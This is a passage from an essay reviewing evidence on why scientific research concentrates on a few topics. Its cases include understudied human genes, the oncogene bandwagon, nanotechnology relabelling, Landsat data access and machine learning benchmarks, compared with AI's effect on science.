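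The fall from 84 to 74 percent probably overstates how much the research spread out. Any fixed list of popular kinases loses share as others become popular, and three kinases with few papers in 2002 (BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2) had many by 2009. The 50 most popular kinases of 2009 must therefore have had more than 74 percent.

Much the same team made the case to a wider audience in *Nature*. In *Too many roads not taken*, Edwards and colleagues (2011) urged biologists to study the proteins discovered since the genome was mapped. According to BioWorld, they estimated that more than 75 percent of research on human proteins still went to the 10 percent known before the genome was mapped.

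Later studies of all genes found the same pattern:

- Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that 5 percent of genes account for half of the publications. Genes that had appeared in print by 1991, 16 percent of the total, accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.
- Gates, Morselli Gysi and colleagues (2021), in *A wealth of discovery built on the Human Genome Project*, found that by 2017, 22 percent of papers on genes referred to just 1 percent of them. The cancer gene TP53 had 9,232 papers, and 3 percent of genes had none.

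Gates and colleagues say that attention became more concentrated after 2001, while Stoeger and colleagues find that inequality in attention has stayed about the same since 2000. Gates and colleagues also point out that we can't observe what would have happened without the genome project.

*A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) has the newest figures for the trend. It divided each paper's count among the proteins the paper mentions and calculated the Gini coefficient of the totals, which was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022.

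These are running totals, which change slowly because old papers stay in the count. But the average protein's total rose from 143 papers to 277, so almost half of the literature was new. If researchers had spread the new papers evenly over all the proteins, the coefficient would have fallen to about

$$0.87 \times \frac{143}{277} \approx 0.45$$

The overall coefficient fell only to 0.85, so the new papers on their own must have had a coefficient of at least 0.83. Research in that decade was therefore nearly as unequal as earlier research.

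### Where the neglected genes drop out

If genome-wide experiments test every gene, neglected genes should turn up in the results. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which they disappear. They collected 909 papers that reported one of four kinds of experiment: measuring which genes change their activity, switching genes off with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, finding which proteins bind to one another, and comparing the DNA of many people. For each kind, they listed the hits (genes with a significant result) and checked which ones appeared in the paper's title or abstract. They then checked the titles and abstracts of later papers that cited the experiments.

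| Experiment | Papers | Different genes among the hits | Hits named in titles or abstracts | Hits named in papers citing the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| Switching genes off | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Protein binding | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Comparing people's DNA | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |

The papers named few genes, which isn't surprising because a title or abstract has room for only a few. The 148 papers on gene activity named about one each. More tellingly, the named genes were far better studied than the hits as a whole, which had received about as much earlier attention as human genes in general. This held when Richardson and colleagues counted only one randomly chosen gene per paper, so a few papers with long lists don't explain it.

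The papers that cited the experiments also mostly named well-studied genes, so a gene that the original team passed over had little chance of being picked up later. Richardson and colleagues note that 44 percent of the genes an NIH programme had identified as promising targets in Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that early in the pandemic, researchers passed over genes that genome-wide data had linked to the infection unless those genes were already well studied.

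A mention in an abstract is only a rough sign that a team was interested in a gene. Richardson and colleagues also can't tell whether researchers studied the neglected genes in the laboratory and gave up, or never studied them.

### Why researchers return to the same genes

Some of the concentration makes sense, since genes aren't equally important. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be hard for people to do without, or to have turned up in comparisons of people's DNA, but they had received 13 times as much attention. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) similarly found that popular genes differ less between humans and macaques, which suggests that changes to them are more often harmful.

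Importance can't explain why closely related genes are studied so unequally. Biologists often number the members of a gene family in order of discovery, as with AKT1 and AKT2. Stoeger and colleagues found that the first member tends to have more publications than the second, although the two usually have very similar evolutionary histories and chemical properties.

To see what does explain attention, Stoeger and colleagues combined data on human genes from 36 sources. They trained a model on 90 percent of the genes, used it to predict the number of publications on each of the rest, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the genes matches the real one and 0 when they are unrelated.

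| What the model knew about each gene | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 430 physical, chemical and biological features | 0.64 |
| The 15 most useful of these features | 0.61 |
| Features plus the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| Features plus the number of papers on its counterparts in other species | 0.87 |

The 15 features include a gene's length, its protein's charge, how much of its product cells make, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Biologists had suspected that all of these affected how easily they could study a gene with traditional methods. For example, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to find and purify. So how easy a gene was to study in the laboratories of the 1980s and 1990s still predicts how popular it is.

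The 0.87 figure is weaker evidence of a cause. Work on mice, flies and yeast led biologists to many human genes, and Stoeger and colleagues show that papers reporting a new human gene cite unusually many studies of other species. But once a human gene becomes popular, people also study it in mice, so shared interest may raise the number of papers on both versions, whichever was studied first.

The past ease of studying some genes also doesn't explain why research has stayed concentrated on a few of them. Among the genes that had never been the subject of a full publication, 83 percent already had data that could help a researcher plan an experiment.

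### Tools, careers and money

A shortage of tools may be one reason biologists concentrate on a few genes. Isserlin and colleagues tested this on the nuclear receptors, 48 proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of these in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Companies then tried to make a chemical probe, a molecule that switches one protein on or off, for every receptor, but succeeded with only some. By 2009 anyone could buy a good probe for all 19 of the most-studied receptors, and for only two of the other 29.

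The companies tried to make probes for every receptor, so this comes closer to an experiment than most of the evidence on genes. They may still have tried harder with the receptors that looked most interesting. But publications on a receptor tended to rise, relative to the others, once its probe came out. Before then, receptors drew interest fastest if they had a genetic link to disease or if disabling their gene in animals had a striking effect. This suggests a link to disease can get a gene noticed, but people need a tool to keep working on it.

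Few people have a reason to make research tools for neglected proteins. Edwards told The Scientist that such tools have no commercial value, and that scientists justify projects by the importance of the protein, which makes it "a circular argument". Richardson and colleagues found that hits were much more likely to be mentioned in an abstract if a shared catalogue offered a plasmid for them (a ring of DNA that researchers use to put a gene into cells). They caution that laboratories may just be making plasmids for the genes they already study.

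Career risk is harder to assess. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that working on little-known genes could harm junior scientists' prospects. Yet Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001 papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones. Of the 602 disease-related subjects they examined separately, 29 showed a clear relationship between a gene's popularity and citations, and in 27 of those, papers on less-studied genes were cited more. For papers reporting genome-wide experiments, the gene's popularity made no clear difference to citations.

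These figures cover only projects that produced a paper. Suppose 80 of every 100 projects on popular genes lead to a paper with 20 citations, while 40 of every 100 projects on obscure genes lead to a paper with 30. The papers on obscure genes get more citations, but a student starting a project can expect 16 citations from a popular gene and 12 from an obscure one. The student who picks the obscure gene also has a 60 percent chance of publishing nothing. Failure rates for the two kinds of project would help show which is the better choice for a student, but publication records don't include them.

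Funding follows the same pattern as publications. Stoeger and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.95 between a gene's funding and its publications, but much of that comes from their method, which divided each NIH grant among the papers it supported and then among the genes in those papers. Their model is more informative. Its predictions of a gene's funding had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding when based on the gene's features and its history in other species, and 0.43 when based only on database records of the gene's role in disease.

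Isserlin and colleagues blame the design of grants, because applicants must present early results and reviewers dismiss work on unknown proteins as a "fishing expedition". That can be only part of the reason, because Stoeger and colleagues found the same imbalance in NIH grants for exploratory research, which don't require early results. Researchers seem to propose familiar genes even without that requirement.

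### When genomic data widened the search

Genomic data have sometimes drawn researchers to new genes. In an early example, geneticists linked mutations in the kinase BRAF to cancer in 2002, and by 2009 it was one of the few kinases that had newly become popular with researchers.

The best evidence concerns genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease. Researchers examine hundreds of thousands of points where people's DNA commonly differs and look for variants that are more frequent among the patients. Before these studies began in 2005, researchers usually chose a few candidate genes in advance, because those genes resembled known disease genes or a theory suggested they were involved.

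Tranchero (2021), in *Data-Driven Search and Innovation*, compared the two approaches using 358,390 links between genes and diseases reported from 1980 to 2016, of which genome-wide association studies introduced 8,661. For the same disease, and after adjusting for year, number of authors and journal prestige, the links from genome-wide association studies were 154 percent more likely to involve a gene that nobody had connected with any disease before 2005. They were also 20 percent more likely to involve the second member of a gene family, which partly corrects the advantage of first members such as AKT1.

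Some of the links to neglected genes could be false. Tranchero's data include links that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests, but a study that tests 500,000 points in the genome would find about five of these by chance. False links can fall almost anywhere in the genome, so they would make the search look wider than it was. However, the links from genome-wide studies were 32 percent more likely to be among the top 5 percent for the number of later papers on the same gene and disease. Among understudied genes, those with stronger statistical support had more of these later papers, as one would expect if researchers were pursuing real leads.

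The advantage was greatest for genes that are hard to study, but choosing candidates in advance worked better for genes that biologists already knew well. Researchers still chose the disease, so the new studies mostly covered diseases that were already well researched.

Richardson and colleagues found that the typical hit in a genome-wide association study was already better known than 75 percent of genes. This can still be consistent with Tranchero's result, because Tranchero compares these studies with research in which people picked the genes themselves. A method can be much less biased than people's choices without being neutral. Longer genes, for example, tend to have more hits.

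Genome-wide association studies also produced only 2.4 percent of the links in Tranchero's data, so they could widen their own part of the search without changing the overall distribution much. Using the leads may require knowledge that only some people have. In *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, Tranchero (2023) argues that predictions from such data strengthen the drug companies that already know a subject, although others had expected the predictions to help newcomers catch up.

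### What programmes for neglected genes have achieved

In 2014 the NIH launched Illuminating the Druggable Genome, a programme for little-known proteins that drugs might act on. It concentrates on three families: kinases, ion channels and a large group of cell-surface receptors. An international consortium is also disabling each gene in mice to see the effects. When Stoeger and colleagues published a list of 500 understudied genes, Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018) replied in *Far away from the lamppost* that this consortium had already investigated 47 percent of them. They complained that programmes were producing data and materials faster than researchers could learn of them.

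The programmes have produced many research resources. *Informatic challenges and advances in illuminating the druggable proteome* lists data sets, laboratory materials and chemical probes from the NIH programme, along with thousands of mouse lines. *Target 2035* describes an effort to create a probe for every human protein, which would address the shortage Isserlin and colleagues identified.

It is less clear that the programmes have changed what most biologists study. The Gini coefficient in Phan and colleagues' study fell by only 0.02 over a period that included eight years of the NIH programme. *The Dark Kinase Knowledgebase*, a product of the programme, reports that biologists don't understand the role of roughly a third of kinases. Researchers could test the programmes' effect by comparing the growth in papers on the proteins a programme covered with the growth in papers on similar proteins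 it didn't.

Concentrated effort can greatly expand what is known about a single protein. Phan and colleagues measured how much detail a standard database holds about what each protein does. For PARK7, which is associated with Parkinson's disease, the amount rose sixfold between 2013 and 2014. They attribute the rise to a British research initiative on the disease that began in 2014 and paid for both experiments and entering results in the database. Between 2013 and 2022, knowledge also became more even across the proteins that were already in the database in 2013, as biologists filled in details about the less familiar ones.

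Richardson and colleagues have tried a cheaper approach. Their free program, Find My Understudied Genes, takes a list of hits and shows which ones have few papers and which would be practical to study. Using an early version, they noticed Sfpq, a gene that nobody had examined in connection with ageing. This led them to hypothesize that long genes become less active as animals age. Their own analysis of several species supported the hypothesis, and two other groups also reported the pattern.

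### How the case of AI compares

The kinase figures show why a study of AI needs a baseline from before scientists adopted it. Kinase research was already concentrated before 2002, so the new genomic methods did not cause the concentration seen in 2009, when 74 percent of the papers covered a tenth of the family. Without the earlier figures, those methods could have seemed responsible. Comparing AI papers with other papers doesn't provide such a baseline, because it can't show whether the scientists who now use AI were already working on a narrow range of topics.

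Genomics also became concentrated without an obvious reward for following the crowd. If anything, papers on popular genes earned fewer citations. Concentration therefore does not require an incentive to gain visibility, and the difficulty of starting on an unfamiliar gene may be enough to cause it. AI may differ, since papers that use it earn extra citations.

In genomics, the new method widened the search, but follow-up work narrowed it again. Hao and colleagues found nearly the reverse for AI. Papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics, but the papers citing them spread slightly wider. One reason may be that genome-wide experiments collect data on every gene, while many AI projects begin with existing data, which makes them more vulnerable to the streetlight effect at the outset.

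An AI system that learns from biological databases could also inherit their gaps. Of the proteins that gained their first entry on molecular function between 2013 and 2022, 43 percent had such information only from genome-wide experiments. Most of these entries give little detail. For 36 percent of the proteins with any entry on molecular function, the only one is "protein binding", which means that the protein attaches to another protein. A model trained to predict protein function would learn little from these cases, and would probably be most reliable on the proteins that biologists already know.

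AlphaFold2 makes confident predictions for many little-studied proteins, even though the experimental structures it learned from are skewed towards well-studied ones. Sun and colleagues found that the share of structure-related research going to understudied human genes stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. But the tool may help least with some of the most neglected genes. Eswaran and colleagues found that little-studied genes are more often evolutionarily young. Fewer species have young genes, so AlphaFold2 may have few related sequences to work from.

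## Did nanotechnology and big data narrow research?

Nanotechnology spread across dozens of disciplines, and cheap satellite images widened the range of places and subjects that researchers studied. Shared datasets in machine learning seem to have narrowed research instead. The effect may depend on whether a new tool or data source comes with a particular research question, as one did in cancer research in the 1980s.

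### The cancer gene bandwagon

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Fujimura defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students, funders and company managers, observed laboratories and collected documents up to 1986.

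Before the mid-1970s, cancer researchers included specialists in hormones, immunity, chemicals, radiation and viruses, and many worked on whole cells or animals. They could not test ideas about the genes of human cells. In 1973 biologists joined DNA from two very different species, and by 1977 they could copy and read the pieces. These recombinant DNA techniques took rare skill at first. By the early 1980s, companies sold the necessary enzymes by mail order, a nonprofit collection supplied gene samples for little more than the cost of shipping, and a laboratory manual gave step-by-step instructions.

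The tools came with a theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. Its supporters said it could unite earlier findings about chemicals, radiation and viruses. Newcomers could use the tools to do experiments and the theory to choose which genes to examine and interpret the results.

Fujimura calls the combination a standardised package and argues that it succeeded because it gave many different laboratories "doable problems". A problem is doable if the tools can answer it, the laboratory has the equipment and skills or can easily get them, and the answer will satisfy people such as funders. One researcher described the routine as identifying a protein, copying its gene and reading the gene, but added that this "may not solve the cancer problem".

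Each group had its own reason to join. Virus researchers had lost funding after critics attacked a large government programme on cancer viruses, and oncogenes let them turn to human cancer. The head of the US National Cancer Institute told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics, but listened when he told them they carried cancer genes. A graduate student dropped immunology for an oncogene after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior scientist said that new assistant professors need quick results to win a grant and keep their jobs, so they add a small piece to a "well-plowed field".

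Fujimura concludes that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because it was a bandwagon. Each grant, job and ready-made product made it easier for the next person to join. The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. It created the category only in 1983, so some of the growth could have come from staff applying the new label to existing kinds of project. But NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

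There is also some evidence that oncogene research displaced other work. In 1983 the head of the cancer institute expected little or no budget increase and said some other work would have to be cut. He had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years, though he gave scientific reasons. Most of those cuts came before oncogenes received much money, so the bandwagon can't fully explain them.

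Fujimura didn't count topics, so the study can't show how much cancer research narrowed. Some scientists joined the trend without giving up their questions. One, who had spent years studying how radiation turns cells cancerous, sent a student to learn the DNA techniques so the laboratory could investigate whether radiation acts through oncogenes. In publication records, that would look like a move to the fashionable topic.

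A neural network can help a biologist answer a question, but it usually doesn't determine which question the biologist asks. Scientists who take up AI are more likely to converge on the same questions if something else, such as a popular dataset, influences what they ask.

### Nanotechnology's many disciplines

Nanotechnology deals with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Governments put billions of dollars into it in the 2000s. Milojević (2012), in *Multidisciplinary Cognitive Content of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, studied the titles of 287,106 articles published between 1981 and 2004, as the number published each year grew more than twentyfold.

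The articles were widely spread across disciplines. Milojević assigned each article to one of 42 disciplines based on its journal. In the last five years of the data, the largest discipline, condensed matter and applied physics, had 16.2 percent of the articles, and the five largest together had just under half. Journals devoted to nanotechnology published only about 5 percent.

However, papers in different disciplines can be about the same topic. The phrase "carbon nanotube" (a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms) first appeared in these titles in 1992. By 2004 it was in more than 1 percent of the nanotechnology titles in each of 30 disciplines, and in 11.3 percent of those in general materials science journals. Counting disciplines would make this look like 30 kinds of research, although it could equally be one topic becoming more common in 30 disciplines.

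Milojević also found that the field's vocabulary kept changing and never returned to that of an earlier period. There were breaks around 1991 and 1998, and after the second, researchers increasingly focused on nanotubes and nanoparticles. Both breaks coincide with new programmes at the US National Science Foundation, which fits the idea that funding steers topics. But a 1991 report on nanotubes also set off much wider interest in them, so the timing can't separate the effect of the funding from that of the discovery.

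The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether nanotechnology papers were narrower than others. Its search terms may also have made the field look more varied than it was, because about 1,900 of the titles contain "quantum field", a term usually from particle physics.

Milojević describes a disagreement over whether the disciplines in nanotechnology worked together. Schummer found many disciplines but little interaction between them, while Porter and Youtie found that nanotechnology papers in one field drew heavily on work in others. Louvel (2015) studied nanomedicine in France and California and found that working across disciplines could strengthen the existing ones. If that is typical, new funding can bring disciplines together under one name while each continues much of its own research.

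### An advantage that faded with age

Hao and colleagues used nanotechnology to check whether the citation premium of AI papers is unusual. In a supplement to their study, they tracked the annual citations of about 18 million papers from the year of publication, comparing those with "nano" in the title with the rest. Citations of the nanotechnology papers eventually fell to the same level as those of other papers, as did the number of times later papers used them as core sources rather than mentioning them in passing. AI papers stayed ahead of other papers even decades after publication.

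The nanotechnology papers lost their citation advantage as they aged, which is different from nanotechnology going out of fashion. If every such paper drew extra citations for ten years and none after that, the pattern would be the same for papers from 1995 and 2010. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a new nanotechnology paper still gets extra citations. It also gives little reason to expect scientists to ignore a temporary advantage, because a doctoral student who needs a job in three years can benefit from extra citations that stop after ten years.

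The search rule may exaggerate the loss. Data on what happens 25 years after publication come only from old papers, and some with "nano" in the title may be about nanoseconds or nanograms. If the search included these, the comparison for the later years would partly be between ordinary papers.

Growth in the number of AI papers may explain some of their citation premium, and it may also help older AI papers keep their lead. If that growth slowed, those papers could lose their lead, as the nanotechnology papers did.

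### New names for old work

Part of the rise of nanotechnology came from scientists giving existing work a new name. In an essay for Slate (2016), one insider recalls materials scientists and even biologists becoming "nanotechnologists", at least in public, and reports that some still privately admit the word is a convenient label for work they have done for years. The same writer credits investment in nanotechnology with important discoveries, so relabelling and real progress can happen together.

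The label "nanotechnology" began outside the scientific community. Grodal (2009), in *Categorizing a Field*, traced it from 1984 to 2005 through 77 interviews, 25 periods of observation and 12,774 articles from five communities. Futurists, government and venture capitalists did the most to promote it and brought resources to the field. This support gave scientists a reason to adopt the label whether or not they changed their research.

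Counting a word can therefore greatly overstate a change in research. *What's in a Name?*, in Advanced Science News, reports Grieneisen and Zhang's analysis of journals that specialise in nanotechnology. A search for words beginning with "nano" would find 21.5 percent of these journals' papers at the start of a twenty-year period and 80 percent at the end. Even if the journals' subjects had not changed, the search would have shown nanotechnology's share of their papers growing almost fourfold. Some of the rise may be real, since journals can change their subject matter.

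Relabelling can look like concentration in bibliometric data. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, ten on each of ten topics, including catalysts, pigments and fine particles in liquids. A funder then announces a nanotechnology programme, and everyone working on those three topics adds "nano" to their titles without changing their experiments. If a classifier now puts all 30 papers under "nanomaterials", the share of papers in the top five topics rises from 50 to 70 percent.

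The same behaviour can also make research look more varied. If only half of the people who study particles in liquids adopt the word, the classifier may split their ten papers between an old topic and a new one, and the field will seem to have gained a topic. Measures based on embeddings or vocabulary have the same problem, because they also respond to shared words.

A better test would follow scientists who started using "nano" after a funding programme opened. Researchers could delete the word and related terms from these scientists' titles and abstracts, then check whether their work had changed more from their earlier papers than the work of colleagues who never adopted the word had changed from theirs. Without such a test, the evidence for relabelling is mostly testimony, and nobody can say how much of the growth relabelling explains.

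A label may last because institutions grow up around it. Rip and Voß, in *Umbrella Terms*, contrast nanotechnology, which became an established field under that name, with sustainability research, where competing labels fully or partly prevented this. The Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* discusses what would happen if nanotechnology funding ended. The blogger's first reaction was that nothing would change, because scientists would relabel their work again.

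Research is also easy to relabel as AI. A biologist who used logistic regression in 2005 would probably have called it statistics, but could now call it machine learning. A study that identifies AI papers from titles and abstracts might then count a paper as AI when only the wording has changed. The software engineering researchers who felt they had to mention generative AI in proposals may have been doing something similar. Relabelling lets scientists benefit from a fashionable method without changing their questions, so the growth in AI papers may overstate how many scientists have moved to new topics.

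### Cheaper pictures of the Earth

Big-data science relies on large collections of data that many researchers can reuse. One of the oldest comes from Landsat, a series of American satellites that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private company ran the programme, charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. The government then took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists pass images on for free.

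*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) used this change to study how access to data affects research. A typical study needed about six images, which cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards. Sharing could save more than the price cut, since ten groups splitting the cost of the same six images would pay $1,500 each.

The researchers collected about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat up to 2005 and used software to identify the places each one studied. They divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles wide. By 1985, some blocks had many clear images and others had few because of clouds and technical faults. The 1995 reform should have mattered more for the well-covered blocks, while a general rise in environmental research should have increased publications on both groups. After 1995, publications on the well-covered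 blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, from about 0.15 a year per block. The number of highly cited publications rose sixfold.

Research therefore grew most where many images already existed, a form of the streetlight effect. But the range of places studied also widened, because cheaper access brought in new people. Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and from countries outside the high-income group. Newcomers were 15 percent more likely per publication than established Landsat users to study a place that no earlier Landsat paper had covered.

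The new places tended to be closer to the newcomers' homes. Outside the United States, newcomers were on average 3,196 kilometres from the places they were the first to study, while Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that established users would have been 5,799 kilometres away. Researchers in China, for example, used the images to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored.

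The range of subjects seems to have widened too. The number of words appearing for the first time in the abstracts of Landsat papers had been falling, but it rose sharply after 1995. Newcomers introduced 2.49 new words per paper, compared with 1.73 for established users. Newcomers' words were also more closely related to one another, which suggests that they belonged to new topics rather than being random additions.

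The evidence on the range of research is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues call their results on study locations descriptive because they did not use the comparison between blocks to get them. More papers will also cover more places and use more words, even if the typical paper stays the same. Counting new places also doesn't measure how evenly papers are spread among them, so most papers could still have been about a few regions.

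The effect continued after the 1995 reform. The US government put the Landsat images online for free in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose greatly and scientific and practical uses expanded rapidly.

AI's career benefits do not yet seem to have spread so evenly, since its users in Africa and South America have seen only weak gains. If Landsat is a guide, this unevenness affects the range of topics studied as well as fairness, because people in different places ask different questions.

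### Datasets with a question attached

Machine learning researchers often test their methods on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a set task and a score. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted how many papers used each dataset in a large online catalogue of results. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets had as many papers as all the other language datasets combined. For image datasets, the top 5 percent had as many as the rest. Papers on human genes are spread about as unequally across genes.

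Age explains some of the inequality, because older datasets have had more time to attract papers. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the distribution was still uneven, but much less so. The top 22 percent of language datasets matched the rest combined, as did the top 21 percent of image datasets.

Teams using the same dataset may study different things, such as speed or fairness, but a benchmark usually defines the task as well as the data. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argues that the UCI archive, a free collection of datasets, has drawn too much effort into classification (sorting items into groups) and regression (predicting a number), at the expense of other problems. It quotes a journal editor who complained in 1992, decades before deep learning, that researchers used these datasets to measure accuracy without regard to any larger task.

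Benchmarks may narrow methods too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews Koch and Peterson's (2024) argument about why several approaches to AI, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded after about 2014. Benchmarks mostly reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. If only record accuracy gets a paper into a prestigious venue, the safest choice is a small improvement to a proven method. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning papers by their ideas, adds that which method wins often depends on the test set, so success on a popular benchmark may not mean a method is better in general.

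Deep learning may also have become dominant because it worked better, and Koch and Peterson attribute only part of the change to benchmarks. Hao and colleagues report that support vector machines remained common in the natural sciences after 2014. That could be because scientists there compete less on benchmarks, or because their datasets are often too small for deep learning.

The pattern is milder in a field that applies machine learning to education. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers that used 172 open datasets and found that relatively few datasets were used very often. But the papers used only 1.2 to 1.5 datasets each on average, so the average dataset appeared in fewer than two papers. Two prize-winning datasets appeared in six papers each and a third in only one, so publicity alone doesn't seem to make a dataset widely used.

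None of these studies shows what researchers would have worked on without the popular datasets. But the contrast with Landsat suggests why some shared data lead researchers to more varied topics. Landsat images cover the whole planet and aren't tied to a set question, so a new user can choose a new place and subject. A benchmark comes with a question, a correct answer and a list of competitors, so newcomers know what to do next, as they did with the oncogene package.

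AI in science involves both kinds of data. AlphaFold2's database resembles Landsat, because it covers nearly every known protein and users can choose their own questions. A collection of 200,000 wheat photographs, each labelled as healthy or blighted, is closer to a benchmark.

### The waves compared

| Wave | What was scarce | Who had access | Did reward follow the label? | Range of topics | How long the effect lasted |
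|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncogenes | Tools to study cancer genes | Most laboratories, once suppliers sold standard materials | Yes, in grants and jobs | Probably narrower, but nobody counted | Still growing in 1987 |
| Genomics | A full list of genes | Almost any biologist | Little sign of it | Still concentrated on familiar genes | Little change by 2022 |
| Nanotechnology | Instruments and funding | Laboratories in dozens of disciplines | Yes, in funding; citations only for a time | Many disciplines, with growing interest in nanotubes and nanoparticles | Citation advantage disappeared as papers aged |
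| Landsat | Affordable images | Mostly well-funded groups, then many more | No sign of it | More places and probably more subjects | Growth until at least 2005, and again after 2008 |
| Machine learning benchmarks | Labelled data and a common score | Anyone who could download the data and afford the computing | Yes, for record scores | Much work on a few datasets; fewer rival methods | Complaints since at least 1992 |
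| AI in science | Data suited to AI | Wide, but with uneven benefits | Yes, in citations | AI papers narrower; most whole fields little changed | Still under way |

The entries on topic range come from very different measures, including interviews, title words and the number of papers per dataset, so they can't rank the waves from narrowest to widest. Landsat is the only case here where a comparison isolated the effect of access, and that comparison covered the number of papers, not their variety. The figures for AI also stop early in a wave that is still growing, so they may miss later topics, just as a study of nanotechnology that ended in 1991 would have missed carbon nanotubes.

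## Is concentration bad for science, and what could reduce it?

Concentration does most harm when scientists settle on one approach before testing the alternatives fairly, or stay with it after it has yielded its best results. At other times it can speed research up. Nobody has shown that the clustering of AI papers has prevented a discovery. Among the possible remedies, free data on neglected subjects has the best evidence, but it helps only scientists who were held back by a lack of data.

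### What a crowded science can miss

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, expect cheaper, more efficient or more prestigious methods to spread, along with the questions that suit them. They call the result a monoculture of knowing, and see a risk like that of planting a single crop, which is more efficient but lets one pest destroy the whole field. In social science, for example, online studies made it more common to ask people about their behaviour than to measure it. AI works best on things that researchers can express as numbers, so questions that depend on context and nuance may get less study.

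Scientists might not notice the loss. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people assume that the hypotheses AI can test are all the hypotheses worth testing. A plant scientist who sees hundreds of new papers based on leaf photographs might think research on crop disease is thriving, although none of those studies could detect root rot.

A monoculture can also spread errors. Building an AI tool takes dozens or even hundreds of judgements about its training, and teams that borrow the tool inherit those judgements. Checking an answer with another company's model may not help much. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who found that the errors of leading language models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Suppose two models each get one answer in ten wrong. If their errors were independent,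 both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is

$$0.1^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.082$$

or about 8 percent.

Messeri and Crockett base their warning about narrowing on psychology experiments and historical parallels rather than measurements of it. They write that new tools are always prone to creating monocultures when scientists rush to use them, but cheaper Landsat images made research more diverse.

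Quantitative evidence from before the current AI boom suggests that biomedical scientists take too few risks. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled knowledge as a network and research as a series of experiments that gradually uncover it. In millions of articles published over 30 years, they found that scientists mostly explored the area around molecules already known to be important. This probably helped their careers, but it slowed the discovery of the network, especially in mature fields, where more risk and less repetition would have helped.

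Concentrating on famous topics can produce more discoveries when a field is young and fewer as it ages. Suppose ten laboratories each test whether one pair of molecules interacts, choosing the pair at random without knowing what the others have picked. They could choose from ten famous pairs, each with a 50 percent chance of interacting, or 100 obscure pairs, each with a 20 percent chance. If they all choose famous pairs, they will on average test about 6.5 different ones and find 3.3 interactions. If they all choose obscure pairs, they will test 9.6 and find 1.9. But once earlier work has settled eight of the famous pairs, laboratories that keep choosing from the same ten will find only about 0.7 new interactions, compared with 1.9 if they choose obscure pairs.

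Uncovering the network quickly isn't the same as doing the most good, however, since some well-studied molecules really are more important than others.

Lu and colleagues argue that new ideas come from combining existing ones, so an approach that takes over a whole field removes the variety needed for the next breakthrough. For example, most AI researchers gave up on neural networks for decades, and if everyone had followed the consensus, nobody would have been left to revive them. Lu and colleagues also point to Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over the millennia after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. In models of cultural change, such losses happen when there are too few people to learn from. AI has a huge number of researchers, but Lu and colleagues think it can lose variety too if they all work on the same thing.

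Their data show that variety shrinks after each breakthrough, but not that this delays the next one. They date the breakthroughs to 2012, 2017 and around 2022, so the sharp narrowing after 2017 did not visibly delay the third. The case for harm also comes largely from studies with overlapping authors. Evans co-wrote this study, the one on biomedical experiments and the one by Hao and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

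### Why crowding can make sense

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1960s that most research is "normal science", in which people who share an approach work on the puzzles that arise from it. Because they don't have to keep defending first principles, they can study a small part of nature in great detail. Detailed expectations also make it easier to notice results that don't fit. A field that has converged may therefore discover the limits of its approach sooner than a scattered one.

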